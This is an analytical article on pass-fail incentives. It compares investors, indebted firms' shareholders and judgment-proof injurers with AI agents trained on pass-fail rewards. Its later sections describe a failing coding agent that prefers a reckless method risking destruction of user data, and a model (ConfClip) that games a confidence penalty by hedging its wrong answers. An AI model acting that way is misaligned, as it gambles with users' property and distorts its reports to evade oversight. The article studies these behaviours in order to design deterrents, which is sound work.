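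The opponent in that model never reacts, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is. *Last Minute Panic in Zero Sum Games* (Ankirchner, Blanchet-Scalliet and Kümmel, 2019) lets both teams adjust their play at any time. The losing team still does best to attack as soon as it falls behind, even if that helps the opponent's scoring more than its own, and both teams go to extremes near the end. But in some of the paper's examples the two adjustments cancel, and the scoring rate doesn't change. An agent repairing code has no opponent, so its situation is closer to the first model.

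The robots have the exact goal difference, but a coding agent with hidden tests has to estimate how well it is doing and may switch strategies at the wrong moment.

### Browne's deadline formula

The unsolved case had favorable odds and a deadline. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, solves it for an investor who can move money between stocks and a riskless account at any moment and wants the best chance of having a given sum by a given date.

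For a single stock with constant average return and volatility, the best policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the stock ends above a set price, called the strike, and nothing otherwise. An investor with 25 who needs 100 picks the strike at which a contract paying 100 costs 25. If nobody sells the contract, she can reproduce its payoff by trading the stock so that her wealth always equals what the contract would be worth.

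The amount of stock this takes follows from the trading rule that Krabichler and Wunsch (2023), in *Hedging goals*, restate. As a share of her current wealth it is

$$f = \frac{\varphi\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)\right)}{z\,\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}.$$

Here $z$ is her wealth as a fraction of the goal, after reducing the goal by the interest the riskless account would still earn. At $z = 1$ she can put everything in the account and be certain to reach the goal. The time left is $\tau$, and $\sigma$ is now the stock's volatility, the spread of its returns over a year. Random movements partly cancel over time, so the spread over the remaining period is $\sigma\sqrt{\tau}$. $\Phi^{-1}(z)$ is the point on the bell curve with a share $z$ of the area under the curve to its left, and $\varphi$ is again the curve's height.

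The formula comes from choosing a stock holding that makes her wealth move with the option's value. The option is worth a share $\Phi(d)$ of the goal, where $d$ is roughly the distance from the strike up to the stock's price, measured in spreads. Since her wealth equals the option's value, $z = \Phi(d)$ and $d = \Phi^{-1}(z)$. A 1 per cent rise in the stock raises the option's value by $\varphi(d)/(\sigma\sqrt{\tau})$ per cent of the goal, so she needs to hold stock worth $\varphi(d)/(\sigma\sqrt{\tau})$ times the goal. Dividing by $z$ gives the fraction of her wealth to hold in stock.

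For a given $z$, the share at risk is inversely proportional to the square root of the time left, so it doubles when the time left is cut to a quarter and grows without limit as the deadline approaches. The share also depends on the investor's position through the factor $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(z))/z$, which is 1.27 for an investor at 25 per cent of her goal and 0.195 for one at 90 per cent. With equal time left, the first investor therefore puts about 6.5 times as large a share at risk as the second.

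The table assumes a volatility of 20 per cent a year and an average return six percentage points above the riskless rate. A share above 1 means she borrows to buy stock.

| Time left | Share in stock, at 25% of goal | Share in stock, at 90% of goal | Chance of success from 25% | Chance of success from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1.3 | 0.2 | 80% | 99.7% |
| 4 years | 3.2 | 0.5 | 47% | 97% |
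| 1 year | 6.4 | 1.0 | 35% | 94% |
| 3 months | 12.7 | 1.9 | 30% | 92% |

The stock's average return doesn't appear in the formula for $f$, so a better stock doesn't call for a different policy. It does affect the chance of success, which is $\Phi(\theta\sqrt{\tau} + \Phi^{-1}(z))$, where $\theta$ is the return above the riskless rate divided by the volatility. With decades left, success depends mostly on good odds. As $\tau$ shrinks, the odds matter less and the chance falls towards $z$, which is the gambler's chance at even odds. For an investor a quarter of the way to the goal, that is 25 per cent.

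Browne's investor ends with either exactly the goal or nothing, which is also the best gamble in the one-choice case. An agent usually can't choose such a gamble directly, but one that can adjust its risk as it goes can approximate it through many small steps. Krabichler and Wunsch point out that the exact version needs continuous trading and unlimited credit, and that an investor who trades only at intervals can lose far more than she started with.

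The policy also cuts risk for an investor who pulls ahead. Krabichler and Wunsch ran it on three periods of past returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for an investor with 100 dollars who wanted 175 in four years and couldn't borrow. In one period she stayed fully in stocks and missed the goal. In another she moved to the safe asset very late and just reached it. In the third she left stocks as soon as interest alone would bring her to 175 dollars, so she avoided the 2022 drop in stock prices.

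Browne (1999), in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability*, sees many advantages in strategies that minimize the probability of a shortfall but warns of "substantial investment risk". Krabichler and Wunsch are more critical. They consider such strategies unfit for pensions because missing the target narrowly counts the same as missing it completely, so an investor who is losing borrows more and more as the deadline approaches, until she either succeeds or goes bankrupt.

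They also give a one-step example in which the bank pays about 1 per cent less than the investor needs, and the only alternative is a start-up whose shares will either soar or lose most of their value. If the start-up succeeds, she reaches the goal whether she invested 0.6 per cent of her money in it or all of it. If it fails, she misses the goal by 1.4 per cent with the smaller investment and by 63 per cent with the larger, but a pass-fail reward gives her no reason to prefer the smaller one.

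## How option holders, owners of insolvent firms and pass-fail agents differ

The owners of a firm that can't pay its debts, like an investor who will miss her goal anyway, have little to fear from a bigger loss. Limited liability means they can lose only the money they put in, and the firm's lenders bear the rest. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, note that economists have for decades called risk-taking by such firms "gambling for resurrection", and that banking researchers widely expect troubled banks to do it.

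A pass-fail agent's losses are limited in the same way, as are those of an athlete trailing late in a contest. But the firm's owners keep all the money left after the debt is paid, while the agent earns a reward of 1 no matter how far it exceeds the pass mark. Because of this difference, owners and agents prefer different gambles and start gambling at different times.

### Shares as a call option

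A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike. If the strike is 100 and the asset ends at 130, the holder buys at 100 and gains 30. If it ends at 70, the holder doesn't buy and gains nothing.

Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, showed how to price such contracts and pointed out that the shareholders of an indebted firm already hold one. Their example is a firm with a single issue of bonds that falls due in ten years, with no interest payments on the way and no dividends until the firm has repaid. At the end the firm sells everything it has, pays the bondholders if it can, and hands the remainder to the shareholders. In effect the bondholders own the firm's assets, and the shareholders have an option to buy them back for the amount of the debt. If $V$ is the final value of the assets and $F$ the debt, then

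$$\text{shareholders receive } \max(V-F,\,0), \qquad \text{lenders receive } \min(V,\,F).$$

The two amounts always add up to $V$. *On the pricing of corporate debt* (Merton, 1973) uses the option approach to price the lenders' part. Most real bonds also pay interest before maturity. Black and Scholes treat these payments as a chain of options, in which each payment buys the shareholders the right to make the next one.

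Suppose the firm owes 100 and its assets will be worth exactly 100. The lenders get 100 and the shareholders get nothing. If the assets will instead be worth 70 or 130 with equal chances, their average value is still 100, but the shareholders now get 15 on average and the lenders 85. The extra spread has moved an average of 15 from the lenders to the shareholders.

Someone who holds an option on another company's shares has no control over how much those shares move, but the owners of a firm have some, because they or the managers they appoint decide what the firm invests in. Jensen and Meckling (1976) built a theory of borrowing around this in *Theory of the Firm*. An owner can borrow for a safe project and switch to a riskier one once he has the money, which economists call risk-shifting, or asset substitution. Lenders who expect the switch charge more interest from the start, so the owner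 pays the higher rate even if he never switches.

### Three investments for a firm that owes 100

Suppose a firm owes 100 and must put all its assets into one of three investments. The first is worth 80 for certain. The second is worth 120 or 20 with equal chances, and the third has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 300 and is otherwise worth nothing.

| Investment | Average value | Lenders receive | Shareholders receive | Chance of full repayment |
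|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of 120 or 20 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 50% |
| 10% chance of 300 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10% |

A sole owner without debt takes the certain 80. Shareholders of the indebted firm take the 10 per cent chance of 300, because it gives them 20 on average, while the certain 80 would all go to the lenders. Their choice costs the lenders 70 on average and lowers the firm's expected value by 50. An agent that earns 1 if the firm repays its debt, and 0 otherwise, takes the even chance, because it makes repayment most likely.

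The shareholders' average payoff is a product of two numbers:

$$E[\max(V-F,\,0)] = P(V>F) \times E[\,V-F \mid V>F\,].$$

Shareholders' expected payoff is the chance that the firm ends above its debt, multiplied by the average amount by which it exceeds the debt when it does. This is 0.5 × 20 = 10 for the even chance and 0.1 × 200 = 20 for the long shot, so shareholders prefer the long shot. The pass-fail agent's expected payoff depends only on the chance of reaching the mark (ending exactly on it also counts as a pass), so the agent prefers the even chance.

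In this example the agent does less damage than the shareholders only because the gamble more likely to succeed also wastes less. If there were a fourth investment with a 60 per cent chance of being worth exactly 100 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth nothing, the agent would switch to it, although its average value is only 60. Shareholders would gain nothing from it, since it would never leave them anything after the debt.

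The size of the debt determines when each of them starts to gamble.

| Debt | Shareholders choose | Pass-fail agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Certain 80 | Certain 80 |
| 50 | Even chance of 120 or 20 | Certain 80 |
| 100 | 10% chance of 300 | Even chance of 120 or 20 |
| 150 | 10% chance of 300 | 10% chance of 300 |

With a debt of 50, the firm can easily repay, but its shareholders prefer to gamble. The certain 80 leaves them 30, while the even chance of 120 pays them 70 half the time, or 35 on average. They give up the certain 80 once the debt exceeds 40, whereas the agent gives it up only once the debt exceeds 80, when it can no longer pass. At a debt of 150, both choose the long shot because only it can cover the debt.

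### What volatility is worth to each

A real firm has more than three investments to choose from, and the Black–Scholes formula covers a continuous range of risk. Let $A$ be the present value of the firm's assets, $\tau$ the time until the debt falls due, and $\sigma$ the assets' volatility. If the interest rate is zero, the call option is worth

$$C = A\,\Phi(d_1) - F\,\Phi(d_2),$$

$$d_2 = \frac{\ln(A/F)}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}} - \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}{2}, \qquad d_1 = d_2 + \sigma\sqrt{\tau}.$$

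A digital option that pays 1 if the assets end above $F$ is worth $\Phi(d_2)$, which is also the probability of ending above $F$ when the assets neither gain nor lose value on average. The pass-fail agent therefore holds the digital option, while the shareholders hold the call option.

Differentiating each value with respect to volatility gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \sigma} = A\,\varphi(d_1)\sqrt{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \Phi(d_2)}{\partial \sigma} = -\frac{\varphi(d_2)\,d_1}{\sigma}.$$

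Every factor in the first expression is positive, so a call option always gains from more volatility. The second expression is positive only when $d_1$ is negative, that is, when $A$ is below $F e^{-\sigma^2\tau/2}$. With a debt of 100 due in a year and a volatility of 40 per cent, the digital option gains from more volatility only if the assets are worth less than about 92.

With bell-curve scores, the switch came exactly at the pass mark. Here it comes lower because Black and Scholes assume that prices can't fall below zero and that their distribution has a long upper tail. Widening that distribution while keeping the average the same makes a few results very large and lowers the typical result.

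The table shows both contracts for a debt of 100 due in a year.

| Assets now | Call, 20% volatility | Call, 40% | Call, 80% | Digital, 20% volatility | Digital, 40% | Digital, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 0.4% | 7% | 15% |
| 100 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 31.1 | 46% | 42% | 34% |
| 140 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 60.3 | 94% | 74% | 51% |

Shareholders gain from volatility in all three rows. When the firm's assets are worth 100, they would accept a fall to about 84 in exchange for doubling the volatility from 20 to 40 per cent, because their shares would be worth the same. The pass-fail agent would give up nothing for the same change, because it lowers the agent's chance of passing from 46 to 42 per cent.

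With assets of 140, the agent is ahead. It would accept a drop in assets to 116 in exchange for cutting volatility from 40 to 20 per cent, because its chance of passing would still be 74 per cent. A sole owner who cared only about the average would see that trade as a loss of 24.

More volatility helps the agent only in the first row, and only up to a point. Its chance of passing peaks at about 16 per cent, when volatility is roughly 100 per cent a year, and then falls. Browne's investor would reach the goal 60 per cent of the time from the same position at even odds, because she can change her bet as she goes. As volatility grows without limit, the value of the call option approaches that of the assets, while the digital option becomes worthless.

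### A $51 million judgment

The Delaware Court of Chancery, a leading American court for company law, worked through a similar conflict in a 1991 case about who lawfully sat on the board of the film studio MGM. In a footnote to *Credit Lyonnais Bank Nederland, N.V. v. Pathe Communications Corporation*, Allen (1991) imagines a company that owes its bondholders $12 million and whose only asset is a $51 million court judgment, which the other side has appealed. There is a 25 per cent chance that the appeal court upholds the full amount, a 70 per cent chance that it cuts the award to $4 million, and a 5 per cent chance that it overturns the judgment. The judgment's expected value is $15.55 million, or $3.55 million after the debt.

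The other side then offers to settle. Allen considers offers of $12.5 million and $17.5 million.

| Choice | Company receives ($m) | Bondholders receive ($m) | Shareholders receive ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle for 12.5 | 12.5 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Settle for 17.5 | 17.5 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Fight the appeal | 15.55 on average | 5.8 on average | 9.75 on average |

The $17.5 million offer exceeds the judgment's expected value and would raise the value left for shareholders from $3.55 million to $5.5 million. Shareholders may still prefer to refuse it, because continuing the appeal gives them a 25 per cent chance of the $39 million that would remain after the debt, which is worth $9.75 million on average. The bondholders would accept either offer, since the appeal leaves them a 75 per cent risk of not being repaid in full. Allen concludes that directors should consider the company as a whole, which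 means taking the best offer above $15.55 million and refusing anything lower.

Allen's figure of $3.55 million underestimates the value of the shares because it subtracts the whole debt even when the company can't pay it. The $6.2 million difference is the value of limited liability to the shareholders, and it comes at the bondholders' expense.

A pass-fail agent that gets a reward of 1 if the bondholders receive their $12 million would accept either settlement, because both pass for certain and the appeal passes only 25 per cent of the time. Accepting $17.5 million is right, but the agent would also accept $12.5 million, although the appeal is worth about $3 million more on average. The agent is too eager to settle, whereas the shareholders in Allen's example are too eager to continue the appeal. If the only offer were $11 million, settling would mean certain failure, so the agent would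 continue the appeal, as would a sole owner without debt.

### Whether distressed firms gamble

Oil and gas drilling allows an unusually direct test because American firms must separately report their spending on development and exploratory wells. Development wells tap fields already known to be productive, while exploratory wells are drilled to find new ones. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, collected these figures from the annual reports of 184 firms. About 26 per cent of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4 per cent of their development wells.

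Exploration is also a gamble that shareholders should like. In Gilje's longer 2015 draft, which covers 1997 to 2010, firms found new reserves worth ten times what they spent on exploration in 13 per cent of firm-years, and worth less than they spent in 27 per cent. Drilling a well usually takes one to a few months, so a big discovery could plausibly save a struggling firm in time.

Gilje found that firms with more debt explored less. On average, firms in the sample put 32 per cent of their investment into high-risk projects. A rise of one standard deviation in leverage (debt relative to the firm's value) lowered that share by 8.5 per cent of its average, to about 29 per cent. In the quarter of firm-years with the highest leverage, the share was 21.6 per cent lower. Firms also cut risk in the years before they filed for bankruptcy.

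A firm planning a few safe years might borrow more for that reason, which would produce the same pattern. Gilje therefore compared firms that had similar debts before the energy price crashes of 1998 and 2008. The crashes hit some firms much harder than others because they owned different mixes of oil and gas. The probability of default, estimated with Merton's model, rose from 3 to 44 per cent among the hardest-hit firms and from 4 to 18 per cent among the others. The harder-hit firms cut risky investment relative to the others.

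This is strong evidence against the simple option theory, in which shareholders gain from risk at any level of debt, but weaker evidence that someone with a pass-fail payoff wouldn't gamble. Even the harder-hit group was on average slightly more likely to survive than to default, so an owner who cared only about survival would often have had reason to be careful.

*How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) reports that distressed American banks reduced both their leverage and the observable measures of their riskiness. This held in 1985–1994 and in 2005–2014, two periods with financial crises but different regulations. Banks are a natural place to look for risk-shifting because deposit insurance lets them borrow cheaply from savers who have no reason to check on them. The distressed banks could have taken risks that the observable measures miss,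 but it would be odd to do so while cutting leverage. Gilje reviews earlier studies with similar results. Andrade and Kaplan (1998) found no unusually risky investments or acquisitions by 31 firms in financial distress, and Rauh (2009) found that firms' pension funds took less risk as the firms' finances worsened.

Among industrial firms, the best evidence on the other side comes from *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019), which studied how American firms rearranged their lines of business after a hurricane strike. Moderately distressed firms closed safe, valuable lines, kept a riskier mix, and then failed at abnormally high rates. Highly distressed firms did not, because they had broken the terms of their loans and their creditors had gained some control over them. If that explanation is right, studies that find caution among the most troubled firms may be measuring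 the creditors' choices as well as the owners'.

According to Gilje's summary, Eisdorfer (2008) tested the theory less directly. Uncertainty normally makes firms postpone investment, since waiting lets them learn more before committing money. Eisdorfer found that distressed firms invested more when volatility was high, as owners with an option would. Eisdorfer measured how much firms invested in uncertain times, while Gilje measured how risky their investments were, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

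Thrifts are American savings institutions that lend mainly for home mortgages. Stock thrifts have shareholders, while mutual thrifts are formally owned by their depositors, who can't sell their stake and rarely vote. *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that stock thrifts had more variable profits than mutuals in 1982–88, and that thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership moved into riskier assets. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) follows two thrifts that were similar until 1983. One converted to stock ownership, adopted a riskier strategy only afterwards, and eventually failed.

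The failed thrift still paid large sums to its controlling shareholders, which makes the comparison with gambling less clear. Owners who expect their firm to fail can take money out of it as well as gamble with it. A pass-fail agent can't take anything out, because its only possible reward is for passing.

*Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) examines 1,160 small thrifts during the crash that began in 2007. By the end of 2013, 11.5 per cent of the stock thrifts had failed, compared with 2.3 per cent of the mutuals. Part of the gap comes from other differences, such as how much capital they held. The statistical model predicts a failure rate of about 2.5 per cent for a thrift with average characteristics, and treating every mutual as a stock thrift adds 1.9 percentage points.

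The stock thrifts had added most of their extra risk during the boom, while they still looked safe, largely by lending to property developers. They resemble the firm in the menu of investments that owes only 50 and gambles anyway. Their behavior supports the idea that shareholders like upside, but it provides little evidence about gambling by firms that are already failing.

Managers of mutual thrifts are closer to pass-fail agents. They gain little from a spectacular year, and Balla and colleagues describe them as secure in their jobs unless the thrift is close to failure. Mutuals' low failure rate fits the prediction that people with such a payoff are cautious while ahead, but it isn't evidence of how they behave when behind.

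A change in policy can also change the incentive. In 1989 the fund that insured deposits at American thrifts went bankrupt, and the government set up a new agency to deal with failed institutions. Sharma and Banerjee (2019) found that thrifts at risk of failure then moved into safer assets, and that stock thrifts did so more than mutuals.

### What holds owners back

The studies suggest that the incentive to take risks is real but that something usually outweighs it. One restraint is bank loans, which often come with covenants, or promises to keep certain financial measures within limits. If a firm breaks a covenant, the bank has a chance to step in. Gilje found no covenant that limited exploration itself, but the firms that cut risky drilling the most were those with bank debt, debt due soon, and more or stricter financial covenants. The banks seem to have restrained risk without specifying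 which wells were too risky.

Reputation can also limit risk-taking. Jensen and Meckling expected a manager known for exploiting lenders to get worse terms on later loans, which they thought would increase the benefits of "sainthood". Their basic result assumes a single period, in which, as Gilje puts it, people decide "as if there is no tomorrow". Gilje also cites a laboratory experiment by Hernandez and colleagues (2014) in which people shifted less risk when their reputation was at stake or others were watching.

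The value of staying in business restrains owners too. A bank's licence and its loyal customers will earn money for years if the bank survives, and economists call their worth the charter value or franchise value. Suppose the owners in the menu would also earn $K$ from future business if the firm repays its debt of 100. Their payoffs from the three investments become

$$0, \qquad 10 + 0.5K, \qquad 20 + 0.1K.$$

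Once $K$ exceeds 25, the owners switch from the long shot to the even chance, which is the pass-fail agent's choice. $K$ has this effect because it is itself a pass-fail reward, a fixed sum that depends only on survival. No value of $K$ makes them take the certain 80, because that guarantees bankruptcy. The effect is stronger with a debt of 50. The payoffs are then $30 + K$ for the certain 80, $35 + 0.5K$ for the even chance and $25 + 0.1K$ for the long shot, so the owners choose the certain 80 once $K$ exceeds 10.

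The value of staying in business therefore makes owners careful only if they have a good chance of surviving without a gamble. This may explain why Keeley (1990), which Balla and colleagues cite on franchise value, is compatible with their remark that the bad incentive is worst when a bank is short of capital.

### When the environment resets

An agent in training often has none of these restraints. When an episode ends, the software restores the environment to a clean state. A coding agent that has wrecked one module gets an undamaged codebase for its next task, and no lender charges it more because of the damage. The single-period assumption, which economists treat as a simplification, is accurate for such an agent.

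Suppose the agent in the bug example has to fix a second bug in the same module within the same episode. It will succeed half the time if the module still mostly works, but only one time in ten if its first attempt broke the module. The careful patch earns 0.02 now and 0.5 later, or 0.52 in total. The rewrite leaves a working module one time in five, so it earns 0.2 now and 0.18 later, or 0.38 in total. If the software restores the module before the second bug, the agent expects 0.5 from the second task whatever it did in the first. The rewrite then earns 0.70, and the careful patch still earns 0.52.

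So the agent has something like a charter value when its tasks share an environment and count towards the same total reward. This doesn't help with an agent that is behind on everything. If the second bug were hopeless too, a working module would be worth nothing to the agent, just as future business is worth nothing to owners whose firm is certain to fail.

Developers can also adapt the banks' approach. Partway through a run, a separate program could check something easy to measure, such as whether the number of passing tests has dropped sharply, and hand the task to a person if it has. The program wouldn't have to recognise every reckless action in advance, just as the banks in Gilje's study didn't have to judge individual wells. But it could not rely on the threat of a zero, since an agent that is behind expects a zero anyway. It would have to take the decision away from the agent, as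 the creditors' control did in the firms that Aretz and colleagues studied.

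## Harms that cost the agent no more than an ordinary failure

To keep a failing agent from doing damage, a developer has to give damage a lower reward than the zero given for ordinary failure. How much lower depends on how far behind the agent is.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that manages a user's files. Its careful method passes 5 per cent of the time. Its reckless method passes 30 per cent of the time, but in 1 per cent of attempts it fails and also destroys the user's data. With a pass-fail reward, the agent gets zero for destroying the data, the same as for failing because of a typo. The reckless method therefore earns 0.30 on average and the careful one 0.05, whether or not any of the reckless method's failures destroy data. Tests that catch damage to existing code don't change these rewards, because the attempts that destroy data already fail.

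Now suppose the developer subtracts a penalty $D$ whenever the agent destroys data, with a pass still worth 1. The reckless method earns $0.30 - 0.01D$, so the agent prefers the careful method only if $D$ exceeds 25. If the developer notices only one loss in ten, the penalty has to exceed 250. In general, the penalty deters the agent when

$$D > \frac{p_r - p_c}{h\,q},$$

where $p_r$ and $p_c$ are the chances of passing with the reckless and the careful method, $h$ is the chance of harm, and $q$ is the share of harms that the developer notices.

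| Position | Careful passes | Reckless passes | Penalty needed, every loss noticed | Penalty needed, one in ten noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 5% | 30% | over 25 | over 250 |
| Ahead | 90% | 92% | over 2 | over 20 |

A developer who tested penalties on easy tasks might choose a penalty of 3, see the reckless attempts stop, and still have an agent that risks the data on hard tasks.

The safest approach is to ignore the thresholds and set the penalty to the value of the data, multiplied by ten if only one loss in ten is detected. If the data is worth 1,000 passes, the agent will be careful in both rows of the table. If the user has good backups and the data is worth only 10 passes, then when the agent is behind, the reckless method is better for the user too.

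But a large penalty can make the agent avoid the task altogether. Suppose the careful method also destroys data, 0.2 per cent of the time. Its average reward then falls to zero at a penalty of 25, and the reckless method's falls to zero at 30. The careful method doesn't overtake the reckless one until the penalty reaches 31, when both averages are negative. Above 30 the agent therefore does best by not attempting the task, and no penalty makes the careful method its first choice. That may be a good outcome for a task with a 5 per cent chance of success, provided the agent can hand the work to a person.

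The agent also has to receive the penalty during training to learn from it. In 100 reckless attempts, there is a 37 per cent chance that no data is lost. If only one loss in ten is detected, there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent never receives the penalty. It passes about 30 of the 100 attempts.

### Rewards with a floor

Some training rewards include penalties but limit how low the total can go. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a calculus problem whose answer is 117. The right answer earns 1, the near miss 118 earns 0.6, and other answers earn partial credit for their working. The model loses 0.3 if it goes round in circles without reaching the right answer, and 0.5 if it leaves out the box that marks its final answer, but its total can't fall below 0. An answer with 0.2 of partial credit therefore loses only 0.2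 for both faults, and an answer with no credit loses nothing.

Other rewards have a floor below zero. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes how Mnih and colleagues (2015) clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 when they trained agents on Atari video games. Scores differ enormously in scale from game to game, and clipping let the researchers use the same settings for all of them. Castro points out that the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), the agent gets the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet.

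Clipping has the same effect on penalties. If the developer sets the penalty for lost data at 25, or at a million, the agent still receives −1. The reckless method then earns 0.29 on average and the careful one 0.05, so no penalty is large enough to deter the agent. A penalty clipped to −1 can deter the agent from using a method only if the method's chance of doing harm is greater than the improvement it brings in the chance of passing. For the agent that is behind, the reckless method would have to destroy the data more than a quarter of the time. Even the agent that is ahead chooses the reckless method, which earns 0.91 against 0.90.

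Scoring an ordinary failure as −1 instead of 0 doesn't solve the problem, because what matters is the gap between a failure and a disaster. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, adjusts these rewards to encourage variety, and clips the result to between −3 and 3. If a developer added a penalty for lost data to that scheme, a disaster could score at most 2 below an ordinary failure, which is only as much as the agent gains by passing instead of failing.

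A developer who has to keep rewards between −1 and 1 can shrink the reward for passing instead. If a pass earns 0.03 and losing data earns −1, the penalty cancels out about 33 passes and the agent is careful. The drawback is that the reward is then tiny in almost every run and much larger in a few, and Castro notes that clipping makes training numerically easier. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* got that benefit another way, by replacing clipping with Pop-Art, which rescales the agent's learning targets during training. The typical size of a training update then varied less than a hundredfold across nearly all of the games, compared with almost ten-thousandfold under clipping.

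*ConfClip* (2025) shows a language model getting around a penalty. The method replaces the usual reward of 0 for a wrong answer with a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in the answer. The model tended to respond by giving wrong answers with low confidence, which kept the penalty small. The remedy was to limit the range of the rewards, which also limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

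### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person "judgment proof" if he can't pay what a court orders him to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person treats the accident as if it cost $30,000, because he can't lose more than that. Likewise, an electric company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

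The company is like shareholders with limited liability, except that the loss falls on accident victims instead of lenders, and victims could not charge more interest in advance. A failing agent whose reward cannot go below zero is an extreme case, because it has no assets. Shavell proves that someone who is liable for all the harm he causes will take no care to prevent accidents if his assets are low enough.

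In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish people who can't pay from people who don't get caught, whom earlier writers had often grouped together. The distinction matters for agents because a larger penalty can make up for harms that nobody notices, as in the move from 25 to 250, but not for a floor on the agent's reward.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under the negligence rule, which makes people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a precaution costs $1,400 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 5 to 1 per cent. It is worth taking, since it prevents $4,000 of harm on average. But if the person with $30,000 is liable for every accident, the precaution saves him only 4 per cent of $30,000, or $1,200, so he skips it. Under the negligence rule, the precaution frees him from all liability and saves him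 5 per cent of $30,000, or $1,500, so he takes it.

A developer can copy the negligence rule by failing any run that used the reckless method, whether or not any data was lost. This works even with a floor of zero, because the agent loses a pass it would otherwise have received. If a check detects the reckless method with probability $q$, that method earns $0.30(1-q)$, which for the agent that is behind falls below 0.05 once $q$ exceeds 83 per cent. For the agent that is ahead, a check that catches just over 2 per cent of reckless runs is enough. So an unreliable check, like a small penalty, will probably deter the reckless method on easy work but not on hard work.

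Shavell discusses several other remedies, most of which have a counterpart in training. The law can require people to buy liability insurance, which replaces a rare and unpayable bill with a premium they can afford. The counterpart for the agent would be a penalty of a little over 0.25 each time it used the reckless method. That is about the same on average as a 1 per cent chance of a penalty of 25, but it fits between −1 and 1, and the agent can learn from it quickly because it applies in every reckless run. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can make people less careful if insurers can't observe how careful they are. Similarly, a developer who can't tell which method the agent used can't apply the penalty at all.

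The law can also require a minimum level of assets. The equivalent for an agent is letting the reward go far enough below zero. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this may exclude some people with few assets who ought to take part. Regulators can instead impose safety rules directly. A developer can do the same by blocking the command that deletes the files, so the size of the penalty no longer matters for that command.

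OpenAI used something close to the negligence rule on a coding model. According to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, the company's coding agents were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across edits the user had made while the agents were working. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not undoing them. Because the reward depended on whether the agent left the user's work alone, OpenAI didn't need a penalty as large as the value of the lost work.

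### Agents with a budget that can run out

Shavell's injurer has a fixed amount to lose and makes one decision. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose budget changes by the amount of each reward, positive or negative. The agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero. In one example, an agent invests a company's money. If the company goes bankrupt, the agent stops collecting rewards, but its human owner may still have to pay the debts.

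An agent with budget $b$ can't lose more than $b$, so the reward it experiences from an outcome $Y$ is the clipped reward

$$\tilde R(Y,b) = \max(-b,\ R(Y)) \quad \text{if } b>0,$$

and 0 once the budget is gone. The value of being at budget $b$ with some rounds left is then

$$v_t(b) = E[\tilde R(Y,b)] + \sum_{b'>0} P(b' \mid b)\, v_{t+1}(b').$$

The first term is the average clipped reward from the next action. It encourages risk because the agent doesn't bear all of a large loss. The second term is the average value of all later rounds, counting only the cases in which the agent still has a budget. It encourages caution, as a bank's charter value does.

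Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an AI assistant whose budget is the goodwill of the person it is helping. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with 90% probability and otherwise loses 20. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which earns 10 with 95% probability and otherwise loses 100.

| Reply | Average reward | Average clipped reward at a budget of 10 |
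|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 4.5 | 9 |

With one reply left and a budget of 10, the agent chooses the extremely detailed answer, because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. The person would have preferred the moderate answer. With one reply left, the agent makes the same choice at any budget from 10 to 50.

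Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, an agent with a small budget and little time left chooses actions by their good outcomes and ignores how bad the bad ones are. With a long horizon, an agent with a small budget instead chooses whatever makes it most likely to survive, even if that lowers its average reward. An agent with a large enough budget maximises average reward, and the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky reply when the horizon increases from 100 to 200 rounds.

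The theorem's condition for risk-seeking is sufficient but far from necessary. In the last round, the assistant prefers the extremely detailed answer to the moderate one for budgets up to 50 points, but the condition guarantees this only for budgets of at most half a point. The theorem therefore shows that the effect exists but gives little idea of how common it is.

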